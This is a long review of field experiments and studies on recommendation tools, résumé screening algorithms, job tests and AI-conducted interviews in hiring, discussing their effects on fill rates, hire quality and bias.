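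Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the gain, but it may well have inflated it. Early invitations also rose for non-technical jobs, by about 3 points, and the model gives no reason for that to lower the fill rate, so the 1.9-point fall is probably mostly noise. Noise of the same size in the other direction would account for half of the technical gain. The evidence for separate rises in hires of recruited and organic applicants is weaker still, with p-values of 0.047 and 0.036, neither of which would pass the corrected threshold. The recommendations probably helped to fill technical jobs, but by less than the headline figure.

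### Why technical jobs might benefit more

Response rates to invitations did not differ detectably between the treatment and control groups or between types of job. This counts against one obvious explanation, that the algorithm was better at choosing programmers than at choosing writers or data-entry clerks, because invited programmers should then have been more likely to apply.

Another explanation is that technical jobs attracted fewer organic applicants (an average of 10.9, compared with 12.4 for non-technical jobs), so each additional candidate should matter more. In theory the effect could go either way, because a bigger pool also changes how many people an employer chooses to screen. But according to the abstract of the 2017 article, recommendations worked best for openings likely to attract few applicants, which fits this explanation. The expected number of applicants is therefore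 probably a better guide to whether recommendations will help an employer than whether the job is technical. A firm with an unpopular data-entry job may have more to gain than one with a popular programming job.

Horton also argues that technical applicants are more expensive to assess. He had no direct measure of that cost, so he inferred it from when employers stopped recruiting. At 10.88 applications, one more applicant adds about 1.75 percentage points to the chance of a hire. If an employer chooses to stop there, assessing that applicant must cost about 1.75% of what the filled job is worth, or $17.50 for a job worth $1,000. Applying the same reasoning to the number of interviews, he estimates that the cost relative to the job's value is 24% higher for technical jobs than for others. But employers do not fully control how many people apply, and some stop because they lose interest in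 the project. He rates the evidence for this part of the model as weak.

Employers' reliance on recommendations may also depend on experience. Barach, Kaul and colleagues (2019), in *Small Numbers Bargaining in the Age of Big Data*, studied a labour platform that recommended some of the people who had already applied. Employers relied heavily on the recommendations when deciding whose application to open, then ignored them when choosing whom to hire from those they interviewed. This supports the idea that recommendations work by directing attention. But the recommendations had less influence for specialised jobs, the opposite of what the oDesk results would suggest. They also had less influence on experienced employers, and every employer in the oDesk experiment was hiring there for the first time.

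### Crowd-out within a vacancy

If an employer hires one of the six candidates recommended by the platform in place of an organic applicant, someone who applied unprompted, the recommendation has caused crowd-out and the fill rate stays the same. In the technical jobs, organic hiring rose, so organic applicants did not lose out on average. Some must still have lost a job to a recommended candidate, but others gained at least as many jobs.

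For non-technical jobs, the same kind of calculation implies that organic hiring fell by about 1.5 points, from 22.2% to 20.7%. Employers hired no more recruited applicants than those in the control group did, so recruited applicants did not take those jobs, and the fall again looks like noise.

Few employers responded to the pop-up, so the experiment reveals little about what happens when an invited person applies. To study that, Horton used about 128,000 other oDesk vacancies for which the employer had sent exactly one early invitation. He could not just compare employers whose invitee applied with those whose invitee did not, because the freelancers and jobs in the two groups might differ in other ways. He needed something that affected whether a freelancer applied but was unrelated to the vacancy.

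He solved this by using how busy the freelancer happened to be that day. Suppose two equally good programmers each normally receive one invitation a day and can accept only one. On Tuesday, one of them gets two, so one of those two employers is turned down through bad luck, while the employer who invited the other programmer gets an applicant. Comparing the unlucky employer with the lucky one is almost as good as an experiment.

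Economists call this an instrumental-variable analysis. It divides the effect of a day's workload on the chance of a hire by its effect on the chance that the freelancer applies. Horton measured workload by the numbers of other invitations the freelancer received and accepted that day, and adjusted for the same counts over the week to separate the effect of a busy day from that of being a popular freelancer. Each additional invitation that day lowered the chance of applying by 1.8 percentage points.

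When the invited freelancer applied, the chance of filling the job rose by 39 percentage points. The chance of hiring that freelancer rose by 35 points, and the chance of hiring an organic applicant rose by 16. The last estimate is imprecise, and the true effect could be anything from a fall of 7 points to a rise of 38. If every invited freelancer hired had replaced an organic applicant, organic hiring would have fallen by about 35 points. The data rule out a fall that large, but invited freelancers may still have displaced a few organic applicants.

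The 39-point estimate is far larger than the 6 points that the model gives for one recruited applicant. Part of the reason may be that an employer who sends a single invitation usually has a particular person in mind, whereas the 8% hire rate includes employers who invited people by the dozen. The method could also have inflated the estimate. On a day when many businesses post programming jobs, good programmers are busy, and the organic applicants may be weaker as well. An employer would then struggle to hire for two reasons, but the analysis would count both as the effect of the missing invitee. The two workload measures gave consistent answers, which is reassuring, but this problem would bias both in the same way.

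Even if the estimate is right, it concerns candidates employers had found themselves. The 2017 abstract offers some support for applying it to recommended candidates too, since the freelancers employers invited because of the pop-up were statistically indistinguishable from those they usually recruit. This evidence is about competition for a single vacancy. It does not cover effects across the whole market, where a programmer who accepts one job may be unavailable for another.

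### The quality of the hires

Horton measured match quality by the hire's hourly wage and by whether the employer gave a five-star rating at the end. For technical jobs, he found no significant difference in either. In the control group, 9.7% of all vacancies led to a five-star rating, compared with 10.8% in the treatment group. But the denominator includes unfilled vacancies, so these percentages should rise whenever more jobs fill. Among filled jobs, the share was 46% in the control group and 44% in the treatment group.

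That difference could easily be due to chance. With fewer than 600 technical hires in each group, the experiment could have missed a fall of up to 8 points. Ratings and wages are also crude measures of quality. Just over half of all scores on oDesk were perfect, because employers and freelancers rate each other in public and have good reason to be generous. Wages reflect bargaining as well as productivity. The additional hires were not obviously bad, but these results offer little reassurance to an employer worried about quality.

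### How far oDesk resembles other job markets

Hiring on oDesk in 2011 was a small commitment. The average filled technical job paid the freelancer about $4,500, and the average non-technical one about $1,500. For hourly work, the site recorded keystrokes and took screenshots at random intervals, and an unhappy employer could end the contract. More than half of the employers considered themselves start-ups. An employer hiring a permanent accountant has much more to lose from a mistake and will probably pay less attention to six recommendations in a pop-up window.

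The market also had an unusually low fill rate. Nearly four in five vacancies ended without a hire, presumably often because the employer dropped the project or did the work in-house. When oDesk surveyed employers about their latest project, only 15% said they would have hired somebody locally if the site had not existed. A tool that encourages hesitant employers to hire could raise the fill rate much more in such a market than at a hospital that must have night nurses and eventually fills 95% of its vacancies, although it might help the hospital fill them sooner.

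Horton suggests instead that the experiment may understate how much recommendations could help elsewhere. On oDesk, every job and every freelancer was already in one searchable database, so finding people was easy. Employers in the ordinary labour market have more trouble finding people and could benefit more from help. But the features that made searching easy on oDesk also made the recommendations possible. The algorithm had test scores, ratings, earnings and signs of availability for everyone on the site. A tool that works from online profiles may have only job titles and dates, and no information about whether the person wants to change jobs.

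In a field experiment, Bana and Boudreau found that people were less interested in an opportunity if they knew an algorithm had matched them with it, although this varied with their academic training. Freelancers on oDesk could not tell whether an algorithm had matched them, because every invitation looked the same.

### Recruiting help from a public agency

The largest comparable experiment outside freelance work used human recruiters. Algan, Crépon and Glover (2020), in *Are Active Labor Market Policies Directed at Firms Effective?*, worked with the French public employment service, Pôle Emploi, on a trial with 7,438 small and medium-sized firms. (The *Review of Economic Studies* published a later version in 2026.) From September 2014, counsellors at 129 local offices visited and telephoned a random half of the firms and offered free help with recruitment. They did not approach the other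 firms for six and a half months but still helped any that asked.

The most important service was pre-selection. The counsellor and the firm agreed on up to five requirements, and the counsellor then looked for suitable jobseekers and sent the firm a shortlist, usually of no more than five to ten people. Counsellors could hide the vacancy or the firm's name so that all applications went through them. They also sent résumés to firms that had not advertised anything, about one per treated firm, which is close to what the oDesk pop-up did.

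Treated firms posted 24% more vacancies for permanent jobs with the agency, or one extra vacancy for every 21 firms. They hired 10% more registered jobseekers on permanent contracts. Hires that kept people off the unemployment register for at least a year rose by nearly the same number, so the additional jobs were apparently not mostly failed trial periods. Firms also hired no fewer people from outside the register, as they would have if they were just replacing them with registered jobseekers.

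In France, recruiting services increased firms' job postings by 24% for permanent jobs and by 14% across all contract types. Total hiring across all contracts did not change detectably, partly because thousands of contracts lasting a week or less make the figures very noisy. As with the oDesk result, it is easy to read too much into the summary in J-PAL's *Impact of Recruiting Services on Firms' Job Postings and Hiring in France*, written for policymakers, which states that firms made 24% more postings and hired more workers.

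The French trial also cannot show whether a given vacancy became more likely to fill. Employers post jobs in many places, and the agency often did not know when or how a vacancy had closed. It could track only its own counsellors' success. Over the first eight weeks, they filled significantly more of the treated firms' permanent vacancies than of the control firms', but the firms may have been able to fill some of those jobs without them. Treated firms also posted a different mix of jobs, more of them low-skilled, so the comparison is not strictly experimental, although Algan and colleagues adjusted for the differences they could see.

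The service gave firms a shorter, better-sorted list of candidates, and that was apparently enough to make some jobs worth advertising. In the first two weeks, vacancies at treated firms received 39% fewer direct applications from jobseekers, and the firms did much less searching of their own. Counsellors did not put forward more people than for control firms. These results are at odds with the idea that employers just need more applicants. The effect was about the same in places with many jobseekers per vacancy as in places with few, whereas on oDesk the recommendations helped most where few people were likely to apply. Pre-selection can help in both kinds of place, because a counsellor can find candidates when they are scarce and remove some when there are too many.

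After the trial ended, firms in the treatment group began posting fewer permanent vacancies with the agency than control firms did, which suggests that some were disappointed, although the gain in hires remained. Algan and colleagues suspect that the counsellors had recommended unsuitable people to employers they did not know well. A recommendation tool could cause the same problem, since employers who have wasted time on poor suggestions may ignore later ones.

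### When easier recruiting attracts half-hearted employers

More vacancies do not always lead to more hires. In a large experiment on an online labour market, Wiles and Horton (2025, *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency*) offered randomly selected employers an AI-written first draft of their job advertisement. These employers spent 44% less time writing and were 19% more likely to post a job, but the number of matches did not increase.

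The fill rate therefore fell. If 100 postings used to produce 23 hires and 119 now produce the same 23, the rate drops from 23% to 19%. The extra postings came from people who were less serious about hiring and would previously have given up when they had to write the advertisement themselves. The advertisements were also more generic, so jobseekers found it harder to tell which employers were serious. In an interview with MIT Sloan, Wiles suggested charging employers ten cents or a dollar to use the tool, which might be enough to put off those with no real interest in hiring.

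Once employers know that a site will recommend candidates, some may post jobs they would not otherwise have posted. The oDesk recommendations could not have had this effect during the experiment, because employers saw them only after posting a job. The experiment therefore could not measure how many of these extra jobs would end in a hire. Its results were promising enough that oDesk then made recommendations standard for all employers.

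## Filtering and ranking people who have already applied

Filters, match scores and rankers work on people who have already applied, whereas the oDesk pop-up and the French counsellors brought employers new candidates. These tools can therefore change only whom the employer considers and how long that takes. As in Horton's model, they fill more jobs only if the employer was overlooking suitable applicants. Even if the employer wasn't, they may save time or improve the choice.

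Suppose the wholesaler has 150 applicants for its accounts job, 4% of them suitable, and time to assess 14. If it picks the 14 at random, its chance of finding someone suitable is 44% by Horton's formula. If a ranking doubles the share of suitable people among the 14 assessed, the chance rises to 69%.

Automated screening can save only a modest amount of time on reading résumés. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) studies a large US company that receives about 200 applications per opening. The paper cites a median of 31 seconds per résumé among recruiters of software engineers, a speed at which 200 résumés take less than two hours. Interviews cost the company far more, because they take skilled employees away from other work and nine in ten end without a hire. If better screening doubled the success rate to 20%, the company would need five interviews per hire instead of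 ten.

### The missing outcomes of rejected applicants

The selective labels problem limits what a ranker can learn and makes it hard to tell whether software chooses better people than recruiters do.

Imagine a firm that receives 200 applications, interviews 20 people and hires 5, a success rate of 25%. A vendor runs its software on the same 200 résumés and picks its own 20. The firm had interviewed eight of these and hired three. Nobody knows how the other 12 would have done, so the software's success rate could be anywhere from 15%, if the firm would have hired none of them, to 75%, if it would have hired them all. The vendor may prefer to quote three out of eight, or 38%, but both the recruiters and the software chose those eight, so they are probably stronger than the 12 whom only the software chose.

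The easiest way to estimate the missing results is to assume that the 12 would have done as well as interviewed people with similar résumés. This assumption is wrong if the recruiters turned them down for a good reason that isn't in the data, such as a careless cover letter.

Differences in strictness between recruiters give better evidence. Suppose a firm randomly assigns each application to a strict recruiter, who interviews 40 of every 1,000 applicants, or a lenient one, who interviews 60. The strict recruiter's interviews lead to eight hires and the lenient one's to nine. Because the two groups of applicants were alike, the 20 extra interviews produced one extra hire, a success rate of 5% among borderline applicants. Researchers can then check whether borderline applicants with high software scores do better than those with low scores. This method provides no evidence about applicants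 whom even the lenient recruiter would reject.

The most direct method is to interview some applicants at random, regardless of what recruiters think of them. The interviewers must not know how each person was chosen, or their opinion of the software may affect their judgment. Researchers can also follow applicants' careers elsewhere. *A Brave New World of Hiring*, a field experiment with recorded interviews, did this and found that an AI assessment predicted later employment success substantially better than recruiters did. But finding work elsewhere is only a rough guide to how well someone would have done in the original job.

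### Job tests and the managers who overruled them

The earliest large studies concern job tests, which collect information that an application form lacks. *Does Job Testing Harm Minority Workers?* (Autor and Scarborough, 2008) examines a US retailer whose 1,363 stores replaced informal screening with a test. The stores made the change in 1999 and 2000 and interviewed applicants face to face both before and after it, according to an early draft, *Will Job Testing Harm Minority Workers?* (2004). Average tenure rose by 10% or more. Minority applicants scored lower on the test, but the share of them that the stores hired did not measurably change, and Autor and Scarborough found equally large gains among minority and other hires. They think the most plausible explanation is that the informal screening and the test were both unbiased, so the test made selection more precise without lowering the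 stores' overall assessment of minority applicants.

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied a later test at 15 firms hiring for the same kind of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Turnover was a serious problem, and half of those who left did so within 99 days, after several weeks of paid training. Applicants answered an online questionnaire about their technical skills, personality, reasoning and likely behaviour at work, and an algorithm rated 48% of them green, 32% yellow and 20% red.

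The firms introduced the test at different locations at different times, so Hoffman and colleagues could compare locations that had it with locations that did not yet have it. Workers hired with the test stayed just over 25% longer, or about 14% longer if only completed jobs are counted. NBER's *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*, a summary for general readers, gives about 15%. The share of workers who stayed a year rose by 7.5 percentage points.

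Managers saw the colours but could hire whomever they liked. For each person hired, Hoffman and colleagues counted one exception for every better-rated applicant who went unhired, then divided the total by the largest number of exceptions possible in that pool. If four green, four yellow and two red applicants compete for three jobs and the manager hires two greens and a yellow, the yellow was hired over two greens, which makes two exceptions. The maximum, from hiring both reds and a yellow, is 18, so the exception rate is 2/18, or 11%. The average rate across nearly 3,700 pools was 22%.

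An exception may mean that the manager knows something the test missed. It may also mean that the manager is prejudiced or mistaken. In the researchers' model, a manager values an applicant at

(1 − k) · a + k · b

where a is the applicant's worth to the firm, b is a personal preference or false impression, and k is the weight the manager gives to b. The manager also gets a private hint about a, from an interview for example. A larger k and a better hint both lead to more exceptions, so the number of exceptions does not reveal which is at work. But if managers overruled the test only when they knew better, those who did it most should have made the best hires.

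Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner than those hired by other managers at the same location, even after adjustment for applicants' test scores. These managers do not seem to have accepted shorter tenure in exchange for faster workers. Where firms recorded output per hour, which covers about a quarter of the hires, their staff were no more productive.

The main weakness is that the data do not include job offers. If every green applicant declines and a yellow one accepts, the manager appears to have overruled the test. A manager filling unattractive jobs could therefore have more apparent exceptions and hires who leave sooner. Comparing managers at the same location reduces this problem but does not remove it. The finding is also an average, and some of the exceptions were probably good decisions.

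### A randomised trial of résumé screening

Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, tested whether software can choose applicants better than recruiters can from the same résumés. The employer was a large company hiring software engineers. It wanted to hire every qualified person it could find and never filled all its openings, so each good applicant it overlooked was a lost hire.

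The company trained an algorithm on four years of past applications to predict which would end in a job offer. Over about a year, the algorithm scored some 40,000 new applicants and gave about 800 of them at least a 10% chance of an offer. A random half of the 800 automatically got an interview. Recruiters screened the other half in the usual way, along with everyone below the threshold. The interviewers and candidates did not know about the experiment, and the company's database recorded the automatic interviews as if a recruiter had chosen them.

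Left to themselves, the recruiters interviewed about half of the high-scoring applicants. Automatic selection raised this to about 80%, and most of the rest had already withdrawn. The extra 30 in every 100 were people the recruiters would have rejected, usually for a lack of qualifications. Their success rate is

extra job offers ÷ extra interviews

and came to 37%. For every 100 high-scoring applicants, the company held 30 more interviews and made about 11 more offers.

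These additional candidates accepted 87% of their offers and were less likely to mention competing offers. Once hired, they added and deleted 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more lines of code per day than engineers the recruiters had picked. An improvement of 0.3 standard deviations would move an engineer from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd. Lines of code are a crude measure, although colleagues checked every contribution for quality.

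Cowgill's draft is unfinished, with some comparisons left blank, and the direction of its results is clearer than their size. In the abstract, the additional candidates are "+14% more likely" to pass than candidates chosen by both the software and the recruiters. The pass rate for the second group would be about 32% if that figure is a relative increase, or 23% if it means percentage points. The increase in acceptances is 18% in the abstract and about 15% in the text.

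The experiment also did not test rejection, which is the other half of what screening software does. It only gave interviews to some applicants who would not otherwise have had one. The 800 applicants who scored above the 10% threshold supplied about 30% of the engineers the company hired from this pool. An employer that let the software reject everyone below the threshold would have lost most of these hires.

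### Why software can outdo the recruiters it learned from

The algorithm was trained on the company's own decisions, yet it identified good candidates whom recruiters had been rejecting. Cowgill attributes this to the recruiters' inconsistency. If they had always followed the same preferences, the records would have contained no evidence that other kinds of candidates could succeed.

In a version of his model, recruiters repeatedly choose between two applicants for one interview. The graduate of a famous university has a 30% chance of passing, and the graduate of an obscure one has a 60% chance. The recruiters prefer the famous name, but mood and chance lead them to choose the obscure graduate 40% of the time. The records show only who received an offer. Obscure graduates received one in 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% of cases, and famous ones in 0.6 × 0.3 = 18%, so software trained on these records will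 always choose the obscure graduate. The pass rate will then rise from 42% to 60%.

If the recruiters choose the obscure graduate only 20% of the time, the figures become 12% and 24%. The software will now choose the famous name every time, and the pass rate will fall from 36% to 30% because the recruiters' exceptions, which used to let good people through, are gone. With these pass rates, the software corrects the prejudice only if recruiters choose the obscure graduate more than a third of the time.

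Cowgill's results fit this account, since the gains came mainly from applicants whom recruiters seldom chose but judged inconsistently, such as those without a referral or a degree from an elite college. The results also point to a difficulty with automating completely, because consistent software doesn't produce the accidental experiments from which a later version could learn.

### A bonus for uncertainty

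Li and colleagues propose that software should experiment on purpose. They compare hiring to a bandit problem, named after slot machines, in which a gambler has to decide between the machine that has paid best so far and others that might pay better. Their rule is

score = predicted chance of a hire + 1.96 × B

where B is larger for applicants who differ from the people the model has learned from. The figure 1.96 comes from the usual 95% confidence interval, so the rule ranks people by an optimistic estimate of their chances. For a single characteristic x, B is

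B = |x − x̄| / √Σ(xⱼ − x̄)²

where x̄ is the average of x among past interviewees and the sum runs over all of them. The full version does the same for many characteristics at once.

In an invented example, 100 of a firm's last 1,000 interviewees had a theatre degree. If x is 1 for theatre graduates and 0 for everyone else, the mean x̄ is 0.1 and the sum of squared deviations from it is 90. B is therefore 0.095 for a theatre graduate and 0.011 for anyone else.

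| Candidate | Predicted chance | Bonus | Score | Rank without bonus | Rank with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avery (economics) | 30% | 2 | 32 | 1 | 2 |
| Blake (mathematics) | 26% | 2 | 28 | 2 | 3 |
| Casey (theatre) | 18% | 19 | 37 | 3 | 1 |

Casey gets the interview because the firm knows little about theatre graduates. After the firm interviews another 300 of them, their bonus falls to 8 points, while everyone else's is about 4. If those 300 did no better than predicted, someone like Casey scores 26 and drops to last place. If their results raised the prediction to 28%, that applicant scores 36 and still ranks first.

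Li and colleagues tried the rule on 88,666 past applications for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. They trained the software on applications from 2016 and 2017, then had it choose whom to interview from nearly 40,000 later applications, with the same number of interviews as the recruiters. Nobody used either version to hire anyone, so the software's results are estimates.

| Who chose the interviewees | Share hired | Share Black or Hispanic |
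|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Software without the bonus | 32% | 4.2% |
| Software with the bonus | 27% | 24.3% |

On these estimates, the company would need three or four interviews per hire instead of ten. The version with the bonus did five percentage points worse over the whole period, but by the end the two versions performed equally well.

The 32% and 27% figures assume that rejected applicants would have done as well as interviewed ones with similar résumés. This is more plausible here than in most firms, because the recruiters never met the applicants and had little information that was missing from the data. Applicants chosen by the strictest recruiters also did no better in interviews than those chosen by the most lenient, so there is no sign that recruiters were spotting hidden weaknesses.

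The more direct evidence points to a smaller gain. The company hired about 18% of the quarter of its interviewees whom the software without the bonus scored highest, a figure calculated from the published results. That is nearly double the recruiters' 10%, but well short of triple. The rate could be higher if the software chose from the whole pool, because it could then pick people recruiters had rejected.

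Comparing strict and lenient recruiters requires fewer assumptions but gives weaker evidence of improvement. Borderline applicants in the top half of the software's scores had an 8.5% chance of being hired, compared with 5.6% in the bottom half. Given the standard errors, the gap could be anywhere between about −2 and 8 percentage points. The software probably chose better than the recruiters, but the threefold improvement is the most optimistic estimate.

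A hire reflects the interviewers' tastes as well as the applicant's ability. Li and colleagues had performance ratings for only 180 of the workers they could analyse. Workers whom recruiters would have favoured were less likely to get the top rating, and scores from the software trained to predict hires had no clear relationship with getting that rating.

### Filters that remove strong candidates

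Filters are cruder than rankers and can remove suitable applicants. *Filtering the labor pool* reports a randomised experiment on a large online labour market in which only some employers could filter candidates. Employers with filters interviewed 3.4% fewer applicants than those without.

The mix of people employers interviewed changed much more than the number. The study measured this with a machine-learning estimate of aspects of applicant quality that employers could not see. Employers with filters interviewed 28.9% fewer lower-quality applicants per job, as intended, but also 36.9% fewer high-quality ones. Total interviews hardly fell, so either few interviewees had come from these two groups before, or employers replaced most of those they lost with applicants of middling quality.

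This can happen because filters rely on whatever is easy to observe, such as a rating or the number of past jobs, so they exclude excellent workers who are new to the site along with poor ones. The candidates who pass tend to know their value. Among employers who actively used the filters, candidates were 8.9% more likely to reject an offer, and agreed wages were 2.5% higher. The study describes this evidence as only suggestive, and employers who choose to use filters may differ from those who don't. If the finding holds up, employers that save time on interviews may lose some of it when their first choice declines.

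### What language models add

Cowgill, and Li and colleagues, studied software that learned from one employer's records. A language model does not need such records, so it does not copy that employer's habits, although it may have picked up others from its training text. The selective labels problem returns when the employer checks whether the model's scores are any good. Zhao and Wei make a similar point about the technical literature, that predicting a platform's private records more accurately does not prove that hires or job performance improve.

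In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people screen candidates for 16 occupations alongside simulated AI with racial preferences. They concluded that biased recommendations limit human agency. The experiment studied people's screening choices, and nobody hired the candidates.

In *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) followed real applicants for technical jobs to a final interview with managers who did not know how each applicant had been selected. The pass rate was 29% when recruiters had chosen applicants using résumés and a keyword score, and 46% when they also had a report from an AI interview. The improvement came from new information about the candidates, so it does not show that a language model reads résumés better than a recruiter does.

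Their other data suggest how much evidence résumés contain about who will succeed, which limits what any screening method can do. They trained a model on conventional information about past candidates, such as their résumés and the role, to predict who would pass the final interview. It ranked a successful candidate above an unsuccessful one 78% of the time for more senior jobs but only 62% of the time for junior jobs, compared with 50% for guessing.

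Language models may be making this worse by writing the résumés. Cowgill's algorithm counted words, so it could distinguish an applicant who wrote that they had "directed" a project from one who wrote that they had "served" on it. If both applicants now ask the same chatbot to polish their text, that difference may disappear or no longer reflect anything about them. The 2020 results may therefore overstate how well word-based software would work on today's applications.

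A convincing test would repeat Cowgill's design with a language model. The employer would interview a random share of the applicants whom the model scores highly but recruiters would reject, hide from interviewers whether the model or a recruiter chose each candidate, and record how the hires perform. The employer should also interview some low-scoring applicants, because an automatic filter would remove them.

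### When a recruiter's judgement helps

When recruiters and software have the same résumé, the evidence favours the software. Cowgill asked recruiters to rate high-scoring applicants from 1 to 5 before their interviews. The ratings helped predict who would pass, but added nothing once he accounted for the software's score. At the company Li and colleagues studied, the interviewees whom recruiters were most likely to select did no better than the rest. Both tests cover only people who had already passed a screen, so they do not show whether recruiters can spot clearly unqualified applicants.

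The recruiters were giving the wrong weight to a handful of things, and doing so inconsistently. The software's advantage probably comes from correcting this rather than from considering more facts, since Cowgill found that a simple formula with a few variables could deliver 70% to 90% of the benefit. A written scoring sheet could fix part of the problem, though Cowgill warns that an employer may first need the complex model to find the right weights.

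A person can help more by knowing something the software does not. Anyone who opened Joan Pratt's original résumé would see that the parser had mixed up her dates, and a manager may know that the job has changed since the training records were made. Interviews are a less reliable source of such knowledge than managers tend to believe. In Hoffman and colleagues' study, the managers who most often overruled the test made worse hires, even though they also had impressions from interviews.

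An employer that wants a second opinion should collect the recruiter's view before displaying the software's score, because a view formed afterwards contains less independent information. Among high-scoring applicants who had not withdrawn, Cowgill's recruiters agreed with the software on 60% when they did not know its choice and on 85% when they did. Dell'Acqua argues on theoretical grounds in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that as software improves, the people checking it have less reason to pay attention, and the combined decision can end up worse than with a weaker tool.

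Employers can cap the number of overrides rather than ban them or allow them freely. Hoffman and colleagues cite later theoretical work in which a cap can be the best policy, because managers then save overrides for the cases where they are surest. An employer can also record who made each override and why, then compare how long those hires stay with how long the others do.

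## Interviews conducted by AI

Résumé filters and rankers can use only what applicants have written about themselves, often with a chatbot's help. An interview produces new evidence, but recruiters' time is expensive, so many employers interview only a few applicants. Software can interview all of them, at any hour, for a few dollars each.

### From a job description to a report

Aka and colleagues describe an AI interviewing system made by the recruitment platform micro1. The system turns the employer's job description into a list of skills and a plan of questions, then interviews the candidate for 30 to 40 minutes. It introduces each skill with a planned question and generates follow-ups from the candidate's answers. Candidates for technical jobs also do a short coding task.

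Suppose the wholesaler used such a system to fill its accounts job. The software might ask Joan Pratt how she reconciles the bank each month, and what she would do if the bank balance and her books differed by 90. An experienced bookkeeper might look for two swapped digits, because that mistake always produces a difference that is a multiple of nine. Someone who had only copied "bank reconciliation" from the advertisement would probably have little to say.

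A language model then rates each skill from the transcript as "Not Familiar", "Junior", "Mid-level" or "Senior". The recruiter gets these ratings, an overall score out of 100, a score from automated checks for cheating, and a link to the video and transcript. Recruiters seldom open the link, so they are unlikely to notice an error in the ratings. Zhao and Wei warn that a fluent conversation can still include irrelevant questions or reward a way of speaking unrelated to the job.

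The ratings can expose inflated résumé claims. Among candidates who finished the interview for a junior programming job, about 21% had listed at least one required skill on their résumé but got the lowest rating for it, and 7.5% did so for all three required skills. An outside programmer who reviewed 60 of the transcripts agreed with the software on 96% of the skills and was stricter in the seven cases where they differed. However, a candidate gets the lowest rating for answering no question on that skill correctly, which could be due to nerves rather than a false claim.

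### Call-centre jobs in the Philippines

The largest experiment on AI interviews took place at PSG Global Solutions, a firm that recruits customer-service staff in the Philippines for American and European companies. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) reports that applicants interviewed by AI were 12% more likely to get a job offer than those interviewed by a recruiter. The counts behind this figure come from the paper's 2025 draft.

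PSG received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025, of which 67,056 were eligible. It randomly assigned 40,103 of these applicants to an AI interviewer and 13,557 to a human one, and let the other 13,396 choose. The AI interviewed applicants by telephone and disclosed at the start that it was an AI. The AI and human interviewers followed the same guide, which covered up to 14 topics and allowed follow-up questions. Applicants then took a test of English and analytical skills. A human recruiter reviewed each applicant's results and decided whether to make an offer, so the experiment did not test hiring decisions made by AI.

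| Share of everyone assigned | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | 12% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | 18% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% | 17% |

With groups this large, the 95% confidence interval for the increase in offers runs from about 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points, or 6% to 18% of the starting rate.

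Of the people who started work, 82% were still there a month later in both groups. The gain in retention therefore came entirely from more people getting an offer and turning up, not from new staff staying longer. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, a summary from Jabarian's university, states that among people who accepted an offer and started work, those interviewed by AI were 6% more likely to stay. But in the draft, that 6% applies to everyone who accepted an offer, including those who never showed up.

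The 2026 abstract keeps the 12% figure but no longer gives percentages for starts and retention. It adds that the productivity of the workers hired did not decline. This result deserves somewhat less weight because the preregistration (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025, *The Cognitive, Behavioral, and Strategic Impacts of Voice AI*) listed offers, starts and retention as outcomes, but not productivity. Jabarian became an unpaid adviser to PSG in August 2025, after the experiment had ended.

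### Why the AI's applicants got more offers

Because assignment was random, the extra offers must come from something that happened during or after the interviews. In the interviews with transcripts, human recruiters ended about 25% early because the applicant failed a requirement, such as living close enough to the workplace, compared with 7% for the AI. The AI covered at least ten topics in half of its interviews, twice as often as the recruiters did. Jabarian and Henkel conclude that AI interviews gave the people making the decisions more relevant information. In the 2026 version of their paper, they call this "controlled variance", meaning that the AI interviewed more consistently than the recruiters but still responded to each applicant.

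Recruiters may also have been more lenient towards applicants they had not met. They knew which interviews the AI had conducted, and they gave those applicants the lowest of three possible scores less often, but did not give them the highest more often. They relied less on the interview score and more on the English test when they had not conducted the interview themselves. If leniency were the whole explanation, the additional hires should have been worse, but they were no worse over the first month.

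The result may depend on the type of job. In Chicago Booth Review's podcast *Are AI Interviews Better?* (2025), Jabarian points out that customer service consists of talking to people, so the interview also shows how well a candidate does the work. An interview for an accounting job does not show this directly. Jabarian also expects current voice AI to suit mainly structured jobs with many applicants.

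### More offers do not always fill more vacancies

The experiment measured each applicant's chance of getting a job, not each vacancy's chance of being filled. PSG had a continuous supply of applicants and continuing demand from its clients, so its recruiters could make an offer to anyone who was good enough if there was a suitable opening.

For an employer with 100 openings, AI interviews raise the fill rate only when applicants are scarce. At the experiment's rates, the employer would need about 1,780 eligible applicants to fill every job if people conducted the interviews, and 1,510 if AI did. If 5,000 people apply, it can fill all 100 jobs either way, but using AI lets it stop about 15% sooner, with fewer interviews per hire. If only 1,500 apply, it fills 84 jobs with human interviewers and 99 with AI.

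A limit on openings could also have inflated the 12%, because applicants in both groups were competing for the same jobs. If openings were scarce, an extra offer to someone interviewed by the AI could have meant one fewer for someone interviewed by a recruiter, and the gap between the groups would overstate the increase in total offers. PSG had general monthly hiring targets at each site, but Jabarian and Henkel describe its decisions as depending essentially on whether each applicant met the hiring standard.

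### Faster interviews, slower decisions

Jabarian and Henkel compared waiting times for remote applicants who went on to start a job. The AI reached them sooner, after a median of 0.32 days instead of 0.51. But the median time from interview to offer decision was 6.7 days after an AI interview and 2.6 after a human one. The median time from application to first day at work was 22 days with the AI and 19 without it, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.06).

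These figures include time spent in a queue, so each review did not necessarily take longer. A recruiter who has just finished a call can decide while the conversation is fresh, but an AI interview has to wait until someone reviews it. An employer that automates interviews without freeing recruiters to review them may only shift the delay from interviewing to review.

Whether the AI saves money depends largely on local wages. If setting it up costs F and each interview costs c_H with a recruiter and c_AI with the AI, the employer breaks even after

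n = F / (c_H − c_AI)

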